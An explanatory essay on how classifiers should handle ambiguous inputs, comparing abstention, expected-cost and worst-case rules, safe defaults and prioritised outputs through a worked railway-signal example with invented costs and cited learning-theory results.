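# Safety and availability in classifiers facing ambiguous inputs: abstention, prioritised outputs and the cost of refusing

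## When more than one output is possible

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, a camera system in a train cab sorts pictures of a signal into green, amber and red. If a picture is blurred, more than one colour may fit it, and the system's designers have to decide in advance what the classifier should do. It can give the output that would do least harm if wrong, give the output its users most need, give a vaguer answer, or decline to answer and leave the input to somebody else. The choice tends to involve a trade-off between safety, which is how rarely the classifier gives a harmful wrong output, and availability, which is roughly how often it gives an output that someone can act on.

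### Probabilities and costs

Most classifiers produce a number between 0 and 1 for every class, and these numbers sum to one (Metzner, Schilling and colleagues, 2022, *Classification at the Accuracy Limit*). Each number estimates a conditional probability, p(y | x), which is the probability that the right label is y given the input x. If 80 of every 100 signals that produce a picture x are green, then p(green | x) is 0.80.

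The classifier's probability estimate can be badly wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe an image network that gave a probability of 83 per cent to "typewriter keyboard" for one test picture and 88 per cent to "stone wall" for another, and was wrong both times. They also repeat a remark that a weather forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, while her estimate of 20 per cent for another day may rest on hardly any data. The percentage alone does not show how much evidence supports it.

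Even perfect probabilities do not determine which output to give, because some mistakes are worse than others. A cost table records how bad each mistake is. In the convention that Elkan (2001) follows in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, each row is an output, each column is a possible truth, and each entry is the cost of giving that output when that truth holds. The cost may be money, lost time or the severity of an illness. Elkan treats predicting a class as acting as if it were the true one, which can be right even when another class is more probable. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a very large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

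An automatic reader of railway signals serves as the example from here on. For one blurred image it computes a probability of 0.80 for green, 0.12 for amber and 0.08 for red. Its cost table, in which all the numbers are invented, is this:

| Output | Signal is green | Signal is amber | Signal is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Amber | 2 | 0 | 30 |
| Red | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Hand over to the driver | 3 | 3 | 3 |

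The worst entry is a green reading of a red signal, which sends the train past a point where it should have stopped. An amber reading of a red signal at least slows the train. Mistakes in the other direction cause delay, a little if the train slows at a green signal and more if it stops at one. Handing over has a cost of 3 whatever the signal shows, because the driver has to look up and judge it. In Elkan's terms, one row dominates another if its costs are at least as high in every column, in which case the dominating row can be ignored. No row here dominates any other, so all four options remain open until the probabilities are known.

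Elkan warns that people easily fill in such tables incoherently by measuring different entries from different starting points. His example is the table that came with a well-known set of German credit data. It assigns the bank a cost of 5 for a loan that defaults, 1 for turning away an applicant who would have repaid, and 0 otherwise. But turning an applicant away has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, and the 1 is a missed profit entered as an outlay. The signal table similarly measures each column from its own starting point, since the zero stands for a correct reading of that particular signal. This doesn't affect the choice of output for a single image, because adding a constant to a whole column raises the expected cost (the average cost, weighted by the probabilities) of every output by the same amount. It would mislead anyone using the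 table to compare total costs on two lines with different shares of red signals.

### Where ambiguity comes from

Here, an input is ambiguous when the classifier has more than one plausible output. The plausible set contains every output that a stated criterion does not rule out. Ruling out only outputs with a probability of exactly zero would make nearly every input ambiguous because, as Metzner and colleagues point out, almost any data vector has some tiny probability of arising under any class. A higher threshold is more useful, but the plausible set then depends on the value chosen. For the blurred signal, the set contains all three colours at a threshold of 0.05, green and amber at 0.10, and only green at 0.50, where the image no longer counts as ambiguous.

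More than one output can be possible for different reasons. Even an expert could assign some inputs to several classes. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an input truly ambiguous if and only if P(c | x) > 0 for more than one class c, where P is the true distribution, not a model's estimate. Their example is an ultrasound image that does not contain enough information to show whether the patient has cancer. Further training does not help with such an image, and the overlap between classes limits the accuracy any classifier can achieve. Metzner and colleagues computed this limit for two round, heavily overlapping clouds of artificial data points. It was about 69 per cent, and three classifiers of different design all reached it but did not exceed it. But a further measurement can help. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap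 when plotted on a single feature but separate when a second feature is added. For the railway, the second feature might be another camera frame, taken closer to the signal.

Other inputs have a definite answer that the model has not learned well enough. Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure of the answer as they are of a coin toss, but unlike the coin toss, this doubt can be removed with a little study. A classifier in this position needs more training examples of the kind it already has.

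Some inputs are unlike anything in the training data. Weiss and colleagues imagine an ultrasound image of a patient with an implant. Few training images showed one, and the network may treat it as relevant to cancer, though a human expert would not be confused. More of the same data may not help in such cases, as Young (2026) proves with a small construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden switch is on or off with equal probability. All the training examples come from one region, where the labels are coin flips independent of the switch, but the label to be predicted is in another region, where it equals the switch's state. A single example from the second region removes the one bit of uncertainty about that label, which a million more from the first would leave unchanged.

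Much of the literature divides uncertainty into only two categories, aleatoric (randomness in the data) and epistemic (lack of knowledge), and often defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data can remove. Young's construction is a counterexample to that definition, because its uncertainty is all lack of knowledge but remains however much of the usual data is collected. He therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce, a division much like the one above. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also finds contradictions in the two-part view and proposes a replacement.

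The sources are harder to tell apart in a running system than to define. Weiss and colleagues gave an ordinary classifier the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and picked out the 300 on which its probabilities were most evenly spread. They judged only 18 of these to be possibly ambiguous. Some of the others were not valid digits, and some were ordinary digits that the model had failed to recognise.

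They then generated images lying between two digits, so that the two plausible labels were known in advance. Classifiers whose training had included similar blends ranked the assigned label first on 53 per cent of these images and among their top two on 98 per cent. True ambiguity should produce this pattern, in which the first choice is close to a coin toss between the two correct candidates. Classifiers trained only on ordinary digits scored 42 and 64 per cent on the same images. For them, the blends were unlike their training data as well as ambiguous, and the top two candidates were often wrong.

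A classifier may also treat an unfamiliar input as unambiguous. Many systems consider an input doubtful when it lies near the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one class to another. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) argue that distance from the boundary means little in regions with no training examples, because the boundary's position there depends on the designer's assumptions rather than evidence. A classifier could therefore assign a probability of 0.99 to green for an unfamiliar signal, and the plausible set would contain only that wrong output.

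The more elaborate estimates do not fully solve this either. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that widely used methods for separating the two kinds of uncertainty overstate the part due to the data and understate the part due to the model. A common remedy is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of model uncertainty, but Young proves that under one kind of training the disagreement shrinks to zero while the uncertainty remains. I would therefore trust a plausible set only as much as the probabilities used to build it.

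### What the classifier can do

Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that a decision can often wait or go to somebody else, and then the source of a classifier's uncertainty matters. It may not matter if the classifier has to name a class at once. In the ultrasound case described by Weiss and colleagues, the system can report probabilities that reflect its uncertainty about the undecidable image, and the patient can use them to decide about further tests. The image with the implant should go to a human expert, whose label can also be used in later training. If the picture is not an ultrasound image at all, no class is correct, and the system should raise an alarm and give no probabilities.

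When the classifier does name a class, it can follow either of two rules. The safest-output rule chooses the output that would do the least harm if wrong. The most-useful-output rule uses a priority order, which ranks outputs by how much it matters to give each one when it is correct, and chooses the highest-ranked output still in the plausible set. The two rules can lead to different outputs. For example, an operator whose main problem is idle trains might rank green first, even though a wrong green reading is the most harmful mistake in the table.

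A less precise answer keeps part of the information. The signal reader could report "not red" or "amber or red", and a vehicle detector that cannot tell a pick-up from an SUV could report a motor vehicle. This works only if someone can use the vaguer answer. A train can slow down for "amber or red", but "green or red" gives little indication of whether it should proceed or stop.

Abstention means declining to choose an output. A selective classifier is a classifier combined with a rule that decides which inputs it answers. The fallback is whatever handles the remaining inputs, such as a person, another model or a default action. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (2023) describes a "safety wrapper" of this sort, a component that checks a classifier's outputs and blocks the suspect ones. The wrapper never raises the number of correct answers, but it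 turns most wrong answers into missing ones, which the rest of the system can detect and manage.

Varshney and Alemzadeh compare abstention to an electrical fuse, which leaves the system safe when it fails. They add that handing an input to a person takes time. When a decision is due within milliseconds, only an automatic stop, like the dead man's switch on a train, is fast enough. The cost of 3 for handing over in the signal example therefore applies only if the driver is awake and has time to brake.

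### The meanings of availability

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines availability as "readiness for correct service" and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Under its definition, service is correct when it implements the system's intended function. A signal reader whose specification permits it to hand over could therefore count as fully available even if it handed over every image.

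In computer security, availability is mainly about access. NIST, the American standards institute, defines *availability* in its glossary as timely and reliable access to and use of information. Avižienis and colleagues note that security restricts availability to authorised actions.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "availability" in a different, statistical sense. The operator of a selective classifier wants a certificate, a statistical guarantee that the classifier's answers reach a target precision. Availability is the chance that a limited set of test examples will yield that certificate. A classifier that meets the target may still not be certified because there are too few examples. With a target of 90 per cent, a true error rate of 5 per cent and a 5 per cent allowance for a false certificate, the operator needs 179 answered examples for an 80 per cent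 chance of certification.

The sense of availability used here is closest to the one in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022), which studies components that monitor a classifier and raise an alert when they detect an error. The paper treats availability as a system's ability to perform its mission. Missed errors lower safety, and false alerts lower availability. For a classifier alone, availability is how often it gives an output that someone can act on. Under a priority order, it is how often the classifier gives the prioritised output when that output is correct.

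The second half of the definition is needed because of classifiers like a signal reader that always answers red. A train can act on all of its outputs by stopping. But if the operator ranks green first, the reader's availability is zero, because it never answers green when the signal is green. Whether its needless stops also count against its safety depends on how harm is defined. Varshney and Alemzadeh reserve the word for outcomes whose cost exceeds some threshold. With a threshold between 5 and 10, a needless stop in the signal table is not a harm, but a green reading of an amber signal is.

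## Choosing the safest output

A designer who wants the least harmful output can use the safest-output rule in several versions. One version chooses the output with the lowest expected harm, and another chooses the output whose worst harm over the plausible set is lowest. The simplest version is a fixed safe default, where the designer picks one output in advance and the classifier gives it for every ambiguous input. These versions do not all give the same colour for the blurred railway signal.

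### Solving the signal example

Suppose the reader cannot hand over to the driver and has to name a colour. Green is the most probable, at 0.80. To find its expected cost, multiply each entry in the green row of the cost table by the probability of that column and add the results: 0.80 × 0 + 0.12 × 10 + 0.08 × 100 = 9.2. The same calculation gives 4.0 for amber (1.6 + 0 + 2.4) and 4.36 for red (4.0 + 0.36 + 0). The expected-cost rule therefore gives amber, although the signal has only a 12 per cent chance of being amber.

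The worst-case rule looks only at which colours are in the plausible set, so its choice changes with the threshold:

| Output | Expected cost | Worst cost, threshold 0.05 (all three colours plausible) | Worst cost, threshold 0.10 (green and amber plausible) | Worst cost, threshold 0.50 (only green plausible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 9.2 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Amber | **4.0** | 30 | **2** | 2 |
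| Red | 4.36 | **5** | 5 | 5 |

With all three colours in the plausible set, red has the lowest worst-case cost. A threshold of 0.10 removes red from the set, along with the column containing the 100 and the 30, so amber then has the lowest worst-case cost. At 0.50, the choice is green. The image, probabilities and costs are the same throughout, so much of the decision depends on the threshold. The threshold also ignores costs, excluding an 8 per cent chance of a collision as readily as an 8 per cent chance of a short delay.

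The expected-cost rule has no threshold, but it is sensitive to errors in the probabilities. If the probability of red were 0.10 and that of green 0.78, the expected cost would be 4.56 for amber and 4.26 for red, so the train should stop. Such an error does little damage here because the two outputs have nearly equal expected costs around the point where the choice changes. A badly placed threshold can do more damage, since moving it from 0.11 to 0.13 changes the worst-case choice from amber to green and more than doubles the expected cost.

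### Average harm and worst harm

The case for expected cost depends on how far the probabilities can be trusted. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) describes two extremes. One is to act as if the forecasts were correct, and the other is to prepare for the worst outcome as if they contained no information. Acting as if the forecasts were correct is the best approach if they are fully calibrated. The signal reader would be fully calibrated if, among all the images to which it assigns probabilities of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08 for green, amber and red, the signals had those colours in those proportions, and if the same held for every other combination of probabilities it produces. The number of examples needed to achieve this grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

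A weaker condition, decision calibration, is enough for their argument. It requires, roughly, that the probabilities are right on average over all the inputs that lead to the same action. An operator could check this for the signal reader by collecting the images for which the expected-cost rule gives amber and comparing the average probability of each colour with how often that colour was actually shown. Kiyani and colleagues prove that under this condition the expected-cost rule is also the best choice for a cautious decision maker, one who prepares for the worst distribution of outcomes consistent with the calibration. If the calibration is weaker still, the cautious decision maker should first shift the probabilities in an unfavourable direction and then minimise the expected cost.

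Varshney and Alemzadeh use "risk" only for cases where the distribution of outcomes is known, and argue that safety requires reducing both risk and the uncertainty that remains when the distribution is unknown. An expected cost accounts only for risk. It is also an average, and averages are dependable only over many cases, so a system that makes few decisions may do far more harm than its expected cost suggests, even if its probabilities are accurate.

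*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical justification for the worst-case rule. Its decision maker wants the best possible guarantee of the form "with probability at least 1 − α, the result will be no worse than this". In finance, the guaranteed result is called value at risk. If the decision maker has only a set of labels that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α, where α is below one half, the best policy against the least favourable distribution is to choose the action with the best worst case over that set. The paper also proves that someone who knew the full distribution could reach their optimum by applying the same rule to a suitably designed set, so using sets instead of probabilities loses nothing for this goal.

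In the signal example, an operator who wants a cost ceiling that holds with probability 0.95 should choose red, which never costs more than 5. If 0.90 is enough, amber offers a ceiling of 2, because the 8 per cent chance of a red signal is within the 10 per cent that the operator has agreed to ignore. On this view the threshold's influence isn't arbitrary, because the threshold expresses how much risk of exceeding the ceiling the operator will tolerate. But the operator has to choose it with that in mind, and the set alone doesn't help. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the set contains no quantitative assessment of the risk.

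Kiyani and colleagues compared the two approaches on chest X-rays. An image network classified the X-rays as normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity, and a policy then chose between no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing. Each combination of condition and action had a score from 0 to 10. The policy that maximised expected utility had the highest average score, but it chose no action for over 60 per cent of the COVID-19 cases. The worst-case policy, at α = 0.02, reduced that share to below 10 per cent and lowered the average score by less than 5 per cent.

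Part of this effect comes from the scores in the table, so the evidence for the worst-case rule is weaker than it looks. For example, a patient might have a 60 per cent chance of being healthy and a 40 per cent chance of having COVID-19. Taking no action scores 10 if the patient is healthy and 0 if infected, which gives an expected score of 6.0. Additional testing scores 4 and 8, which gives 5.6. The expected-utility policy would therefore send this patient home untreated. Few doctors would agree, and a defender of expected utility could reply that the table understates the harm of a missed infection. If missing one were ten times as bad, the same policy would order the test. The experiment shows that the worst-case rule gives some protection when the table understates serious harms, but not that maximising expected utility is wrong when the table is right.

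### Harms outside the plausible set

The worst-case rule offers no protection against labels that have dropped out of the set. In the signal example with a threshold of 0.10, an amber reading of a red signal could cost a million instead of 30 and the rule would still choose amber. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, repair this by asking for the worst expected cost that is consistent with the set's guarantee. If the true label lies in the set with probability at least 1 − α, an unfavourable distribution can put 1 − α on the worst label inside the set and α on the worst label outside it. The cost of an action is then

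worst cost inside + α × (worst cost outside − worst cost inside),

where the second term applies only if the worst cost outside is the larger of the two.

If the set is green and amber, and α, the probability of the missing red, is 0.08, green comes to 10 + 0.08 × 90 = 17.2 and amber to 2 + 0.08 × 28 = 4.24. Red stays at 5, because it costs nothing if the signal is red. Amber is still the choice, but if an amber reading of a red signal cost 60 instead of 30, amber would come to 6.64 and the train would stop. The excluded label affects the decision again, in proportion to its cost and its possible probability.

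Wang and Dobriban tested the formula on the same X-ray task. With the original scores converted into losses, their method performed similarly to the earlier worst-case method, though it made fewer critical mistakes and had a slightly higher average loss. They then multiplied the losses for severe mismatches by ten, so that taking no action on a COVID-19 case carried a loss of 100. As α grew, the earlier method's average loss rose sharply, while the new method's loss stayed stable and it almost eliminated critical mistakes. The new method's average loss nearly matched that of the policy that minimised expected cost. This partly supports the defender of expected cost, because that policy was hard to beat on average when the losses reflected the serious harms. In a second test, a toy driving task built from road images, the earlier method began to do worse once α passed about 0.03.

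### Constraints on the order of outputs

A designer who does not want to put a number on every harm may still know that certain outputs are unacceptable in certain circumstances. A safe-ordering constraint expresses this knowledge in the form "if the input meets this condition, the classifier's scores must be in this order". Suppose the signal reader receives a report from the track along with each picture. One constraint could be that if the report shows a train in the next section, green must score lower than both amber and red.

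A self-correcting network enforces such constraints by adding a layer to the end of an ordinary classifier. For each input, the layer checks which conditions hold and collects their ordering requirements. It then looks for a ranking of the outputs that satisfies them all, keeping the original order where it can, and reassigns the original scores in that ranking. The classifier scores the blurred signal 0.80 for green, 0.12 for amber and 0.08 for red. If there is a train in the next section, the layer must move green to the bottom, but it can leave amber above red. The corrected scores are 0.80 for amber, 0.12 for red and 0.08 for green, so the output is amber. If the section is empty, the layer leaves the scores unchanged.

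After a correction, the scores are no longer estimates of probability, because the layer has only moved the largest one to an output that the constraint permits. A corrected score of 0.8 for amber does not mean that the signal is 80 per cent likely to be amber, and it would be a mistake to use the corrected scores to calculate expected losses.

Sometimes no ranking satisfies every constraint. Suppose a second constraint requires green to score higher than red whenever a radio message reports that the signal has cleared. If the message arrives while the track report shows a train ahead, green must score both lower and higher than red, so the network must abstain. A faulty sensor can cause such a conflict even if each constraint is sensible by itself, so a designer needs to check which conditions can occur together and decide what the train should do when the constraints conflict.

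Whenever the network gives a ranking, the ranking is guaranteed to satisfy every constraint that applies. This holds even for unfamiliar inputs, because the layer checks each input as it arrives and does not rely on the classifier having learned the constraint. The layer also preserves accuracy in a limited sense, because it keeps the original top output on top whenever the constraints allow it. A correction can therefore replace a right answer with a wrong one only where the constraints forbid the right answer, for example when the track report is false and the signal really is green.

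Satisfying these constraints does not make the classifier accurate. A network that always ranked red first, amber second and green last would satisfy the first constraint on every input, but would misread every green and amber signal. In the worked example, amber satisfies the constraint even if the signal is red, because the constraint only concerns green. *CAffNet* (2026), which builds linear limits on a network's outputs into its architecture, includes a similar warning that its guarantees cover only the specified constraints. They do not ensure that those constraints are complete or that the model of the surrounding system is accurate.

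When the output is a number, such as a speed, a designer can also blend a useful answer with a safe one. *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (2025) combines a network trained for the task with a "safe" network, in proportions that keep the result within the limits for every possible input. Labels usually can't be blended. Like a fixed safe default, the method also requires a safe answer for every input.

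### Is there a safe default?

A fixed default is attractive because it only needs probabilities good enough to show that an input is ambiguous. When the classifier rules nothing out, the worst-case rule always gives the same output, which is red in the signal example. A fixed default gives this output for every ambiguous input, even when the classifier has ruled out the most dangerous possibilities.

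The argument for choosing the safest output assumes that the designer can rank the outputs by harm in advance. Varshney and Alemzadeh think this is often possible for decisions such as loan approval, where there are few outcomes and it is often obvious which are bad, although the answer can depend on whose perspective the designer takes. For machines that act in the physical world, they consider it nearly impossible even to list all the outcomes, let alone work out how harmful each would be. The signal reader has only three outputs, but far more than three things can happen to the train afterwards, and the harm depends on which of them does.

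The designer could use a partial ranking. In *PoSafeNet* (2026), a method for controlling machines under several safety requirements, the designer sets priorities only where they are needed and leaves incomparable requirements unranked. This avoids inventing priorities. But a fixed default needs a single safest output, and a partial ranking may leave two candidates without ranking one above the other.

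The argument also assumes that one of the outputs is harmless, which is true in some tasks. Kiyani and colleagues also tested their worst-case policy on film recommendations, where not recommending a film scores zero whatever the user would have thought of it. In the X-ray task, additional testing comes closest to being harmless, because its lowest score is 4, compared with 2 for antibiotics and for quarantine and 0 for no action. But the 4 is for testing a healthy patient, for whom no action would have scored 10.

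That gap matters because the default will often be unnecessary. The argument holds only if these unnecessary uses do little harm, and that depends on the input. For the blurred signal, red has an expected cost of 4.36, only 0.36 more than amber. Another image might have a probability of 0.88 for green, 0.12 for amber and zero for red. It is still ambiguous at a threshold of 0.10, so a fixed default stops the train, at an expected cost of 4.76 compared with 1.2 for green. One such stop is a nuisance, but fog can make every signal on a line ambiguous, and then every train stops. Even in the film task, where the safe output was harmless, the worst-case policy lost 15 per cent of the average utility while cutting recommendations of films that users had rated 1 or 2 by 75 per cent.

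The choice is harder when a carriage is on fire in a tunnel and the reader meets a blurred signal before the train reaches the exit. The default output is red, so the train stops, and the passengers have to escape through smoke when they could have been outside in a minute. If needless stops here cost 200 instead of 5 and 3, red has a worst-case cost of 200, against 100 for green and 30 for amber. Red was the most cautious output on open track but is now the most dangerous, although the picture and its probabilities are the same. Amber is now the safest output, but it still carries a risk, because the signal may be red and there may be a train ahead.

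A defender of safe defaults can reply that the ranking should depend on the context. Varshney and Alemzadeh allow the cost of a mistake to depend on the input, so the same mistake may be harmful in one situation and not in another. The designer could write one cost table for open track and another for a burning train in a tunnel, or add a constraint that red must score lower than amber when both smoke and a tunnel are present.

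This answers the tunnel case but loses much of the appeal of a fixed default. Somebody has to think of the tunnel before the accident, and the system has to recognise that it is in one and that the train is on fire. Whether there is a fire may itself be ambiguous. If a smoke detector's reading implies a 0.02 probability of a real fire, the expected loss from red rises from 4.36 to about 7.95, while that from amber stays at 4.0. Under the worst-case rule, the system ignores the possible fire and stops the train if the threshold is 0.05, but keeps the train moving if it is 0.01.

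## Defining usefulness through prioritised outputs

Because a safe default can stop every train on a line, an operator also has to define what makes a classifier useful. Early work in learning theory measured usefulness by how rarely a program declines to answer. That measure doesn't account for which answers the program gives, so a later approach ranks the outputs by importance.

### Reliable and useful learning

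Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, study algorithms that learn a yes-or-no concept from examples and produce a program that can output "yes", "no" or "I don't know". They call an algorithm reliable if its program outputs "yes" only for positive cases and "no" only for negative ones. Reliability alone is trivial to achieve, because a program that always outputs "I don't know" never makes an error. They therefore also require the algorithm to be useful, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, its program outputs "I don't know" for less than a fraction ε of the inputs that occur in practice.

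Reliability must hold for every input, however rare, while usefulness is averaged over the inputs that actually occur. Rivest and Sloan illustrate this with the concept of a dependent in tax law. A program can output "I don't know" for a taxpayer's great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died and still be useful, because such cases almost never occur, but it must not misclassify her.

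Their method keeps a list of every candidate rule that fits the examples so far, and the program answers only if all the candidates agree. The true rule is always on the list, so a unanimous answer must be right. In the terms used here, an output is in the plausible set if at least one remaining candidate gives it. For complicated concepts the full list would be too long to manage, so a teacher breaks the concept into simple parts and teaches them one at a time, and the program keeps a short list for each part.

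Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows* (KWIK), removed the assumption that inputs come from a fixed distribution. In their model, an adversary chooses the true rule from a known set of hypotheses and then chooses the inputs one by one. For each input, the learner either makes a prediction or outputs "I don't know" and then observes the correct answer. A single inaccurate prediction makes the run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The learner is useful if the total number of abstentions stays below a fixed bound, whatever inputs the adversary chooses.

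Their example is a bar with one customer who starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two people are. With 20 regular customers there are over a million possible groups, and an owner who memorised the result for each group might have to abstain once for each one. But there are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to assign the two roles. If the owner abstains only when the remaining assignments disagree, the result after each abstention eliminates at least one of them. In general, this method needs at most N − 1 abstentions for N hypotheses.

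### Trading mistakes for abstentions

N − 1 is large when there are many hypotheses. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) give the example of a rule that is positive for only one binary number, like a lock that opens to a single code. With 20-bit codes, a learner that may never be wrong must abstain on every new code until the right one appears, which could mean abstaining 1,048,575 times. A learner allowed one mistake never has to abstain, because it can answer "no" until it is wrong, and that mistake reveals the code.

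Most sets of hypotheses do not allow such a large saving, but Sayedi and colleagues prove that a few permitted mistakes always help considerably. If the learner may make k mistakes, it needs at most

(k + 1) × N^(1/(k + 1))

abstentions. For a million hypotheses, the bound falls quickly:

| Mistakes allowed | Bound on abstentions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |

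In the proof for one mistake, the learner keeps a list of the remaining hypotheses and, for each input, counts how many give each answer. If the smaller group contains at least 1,000 hypotheses (the square root of a million), the learner abstains. The correct answer then eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. If the smaller group contains fewer than 1,000, the learner gives the majority's answer. If that answer is wrong, only the smaller group remains, and the learner can avoid another mistake by abstaining fewer than 1,000 more times. The learner therefore abstains at most 2,000 times in total.

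A learner allowed two mistakes can start with a cut-off of 10,000. It abstains at most 100 times before its first mistake, and that mistake leaves fewer than 10,000 hypotheses and one more permitted mistake. By the argument above, it then abstains at most 200 more times. Sayedi and colleagues compare the problem to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with only one egg has to try every floor from the bottom up, while someone with two can skip floors and, if the first egg breaks, use the second to search the floors they skipped.

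The formula gives only an upper bound, and a learner can often do better. A more careful choice of cut-off reduces the bound from 2,000 abstentions to about 1,414. If the learner may make 20 mistakes, it needs no abstentions, although the formula gives a bound of about 40. It can always follow the majority, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the hypotheses.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The set of hypotheses must be finite and contain the true rule, there must be only two labels, and the labels must be noise-free. In the version with mistakes, the learner must also see the correct answer after every input, including those it has answered. The learner also needs enough computing time to check every hypothesis, which is often impractical. Demaine and Zadimoghaddam (2014), in *Learning Disjunctions*, developed faster algorithms for one family of rules. *Agnostic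 KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) describes the need for an exactly correct hypothesis as a major limitation of the standard model and presents a version for learners without one. *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction* (2016) instead combines an existing group of classifiers with labelled and unlabelled data, and works out the complete trade-off between errors and abstentions in that setting.

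The assumption about noise fails for the signal reader, because two signals of different colours can produce the same blurred image. Li and colleagues consider a simple noisy case in which a learner estimates the probability that a biased coin lands heads. To be within 0.05 of the true probability with 95 per cent confidence, the learner needs 738 abstentions, compared with one if it could observe the probability directly. After 738 similar images, the signal reader would have a good estimate of how often they show green, but the next one would be just as ambiguous as the first, and the reader would still need a rule for choosing an output.

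### Ranking the outputs

Counting abstentions treats all answers alike, so a signal reader that always answers red gets the same usefulness score as one that reads every signal correctly. Counting mistakes has the same weakness, because one of the k permitted mistakes might be a needless stop and another a collision. *Reliable prediction* (jessicat, 2016), an entry in an AI alignment wiki, considers settings where a single mistaken prediction can be catastrophic. In those settings, no mistakes should be permitted, regardless of how many abstentions that would prevent.

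A priority order ranks the answers by usefulness. If green ranks first, a reader following the most-useful-output rule answers green whenever the plausible set includes green. The reader's availability is therefore the share of green signals whose plausible set includes green. Lowering the threshold raises this share but also makes the reader answer green for more signals that are not green.

A classifier can achieve availability for green by always answering green, just as Rivest and Sloan's trivial program achieves reliability by always outputting "I don't know". Availability for one output is therefore of little use as a measure unless the operator also knows how often that answer is wrong and how much harm those errors cause.

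Suppose a train passes 1,000 signals that show only green or red, of which 940 are green and 60 are red. The reader finds 200 ambiguous, of which 190 are green and 10 are red, and it reads the other 800 correctly. It cannot tell the 200 apart, so it gives the same answer for all of them. The cost table assigns 5 to a needless stop and 100 to reading a red signal as green.

| Answer for the 200 ambiguous signals | Needless stops | Dangerous errors | Availability for green | Availability for red | Total cost |
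|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | 190 | 0 | 79.8% | 100% | 950 |
| Always green | 0 | 10 | 100% | 83.3% | 1,000 |

The safest-output rule answers red. It prevents all 10 dangerous errors, but the train stops needlessly at 190 signals, and the reader identifies only 750 of the 940 green ones. With green ranked first, the most-useful-output rule answers green and identifies all 940, at the price of the 10 dangerous errors. (The reader could also hand the 200 signals over to the driver, which has costs of its own.)

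Always answering red causes 19 needless stops for each dangerous error it prevents, so it has the lower total cost if a dangerous error costs more than 19 times as much as a needless stop. In the cost table the ratio is 20, so always answering red costs slightly less than always answering green. If 9 of the 200 ambiguous signals were red instead of 10, always answering red would cost 955 and always answering green would cost 900. An operator would need very good estimates of both the costs and the proportion of red signals to be confident in either policy.

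If the operator ranks red first, the conflict disappears. Red is in the plausible set of all 200 ambiguous signals, so the most-useful-output rule and the safest-output rule both give red. Availability is now the share of red signals that the reader identifies, which is 100 per cent. The train still stops needlessly 190 times, but the measure of availability no longer includes those stops, so it makes sense to report availability for every output, not just the top-ranked one.

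The two rules also agree on a line with all three colours. If the order is red, amber, green, the most-useful-output rule gives the same colour as the worst-case version of the safest-output rule, whatever the plausible set, because the order matches the cost table. The cost is at most 5 when the reader wrongly gives a colour that ranks above the true one, and at least 10 when the colour ranks below it. The rules disagree again in the burning tunnel, where a red-first order still stops the train although amber is the safest output.

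### Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson classification

Under the most-useful-output rule, the designer chooses the threshold. Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson classification instead calculates thresholds from data so that the classifier rarely misses the important classes. It builds on a method for two classes, in which the designer sets a limit on the more serious error, such as classifying a sick person as healthy, and an algorithm then makes the other error as small as that limit allows. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended this method to any number of ranked classes.

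Number the classes from 1, the most important, to m, the least important. The under-classification error of class i is the probability that the classifier puts a member of class i into a less important class:

R_i = P(output > i | true class = i).

The designer sets a limit, α_i, on this error for every class except the last, which has no class below it. Among the classifiers that meet these limits, the method looks for the one that makes the fewest other errors, all of which place an input in a more important class than its own.

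Nobody can observe the true error rates, so a classifier that stays within the limits on a sample may still exceed them in use. The designer also sets a tolerance, δ_i, for the probability that the finished classifier exceeds the limit α_i. If both are 5 per cent and the designer repeated the whole procedure many times on fresh data, at most 5 per cent of the resulting classifiers would miss more than 5 per cent of class i.

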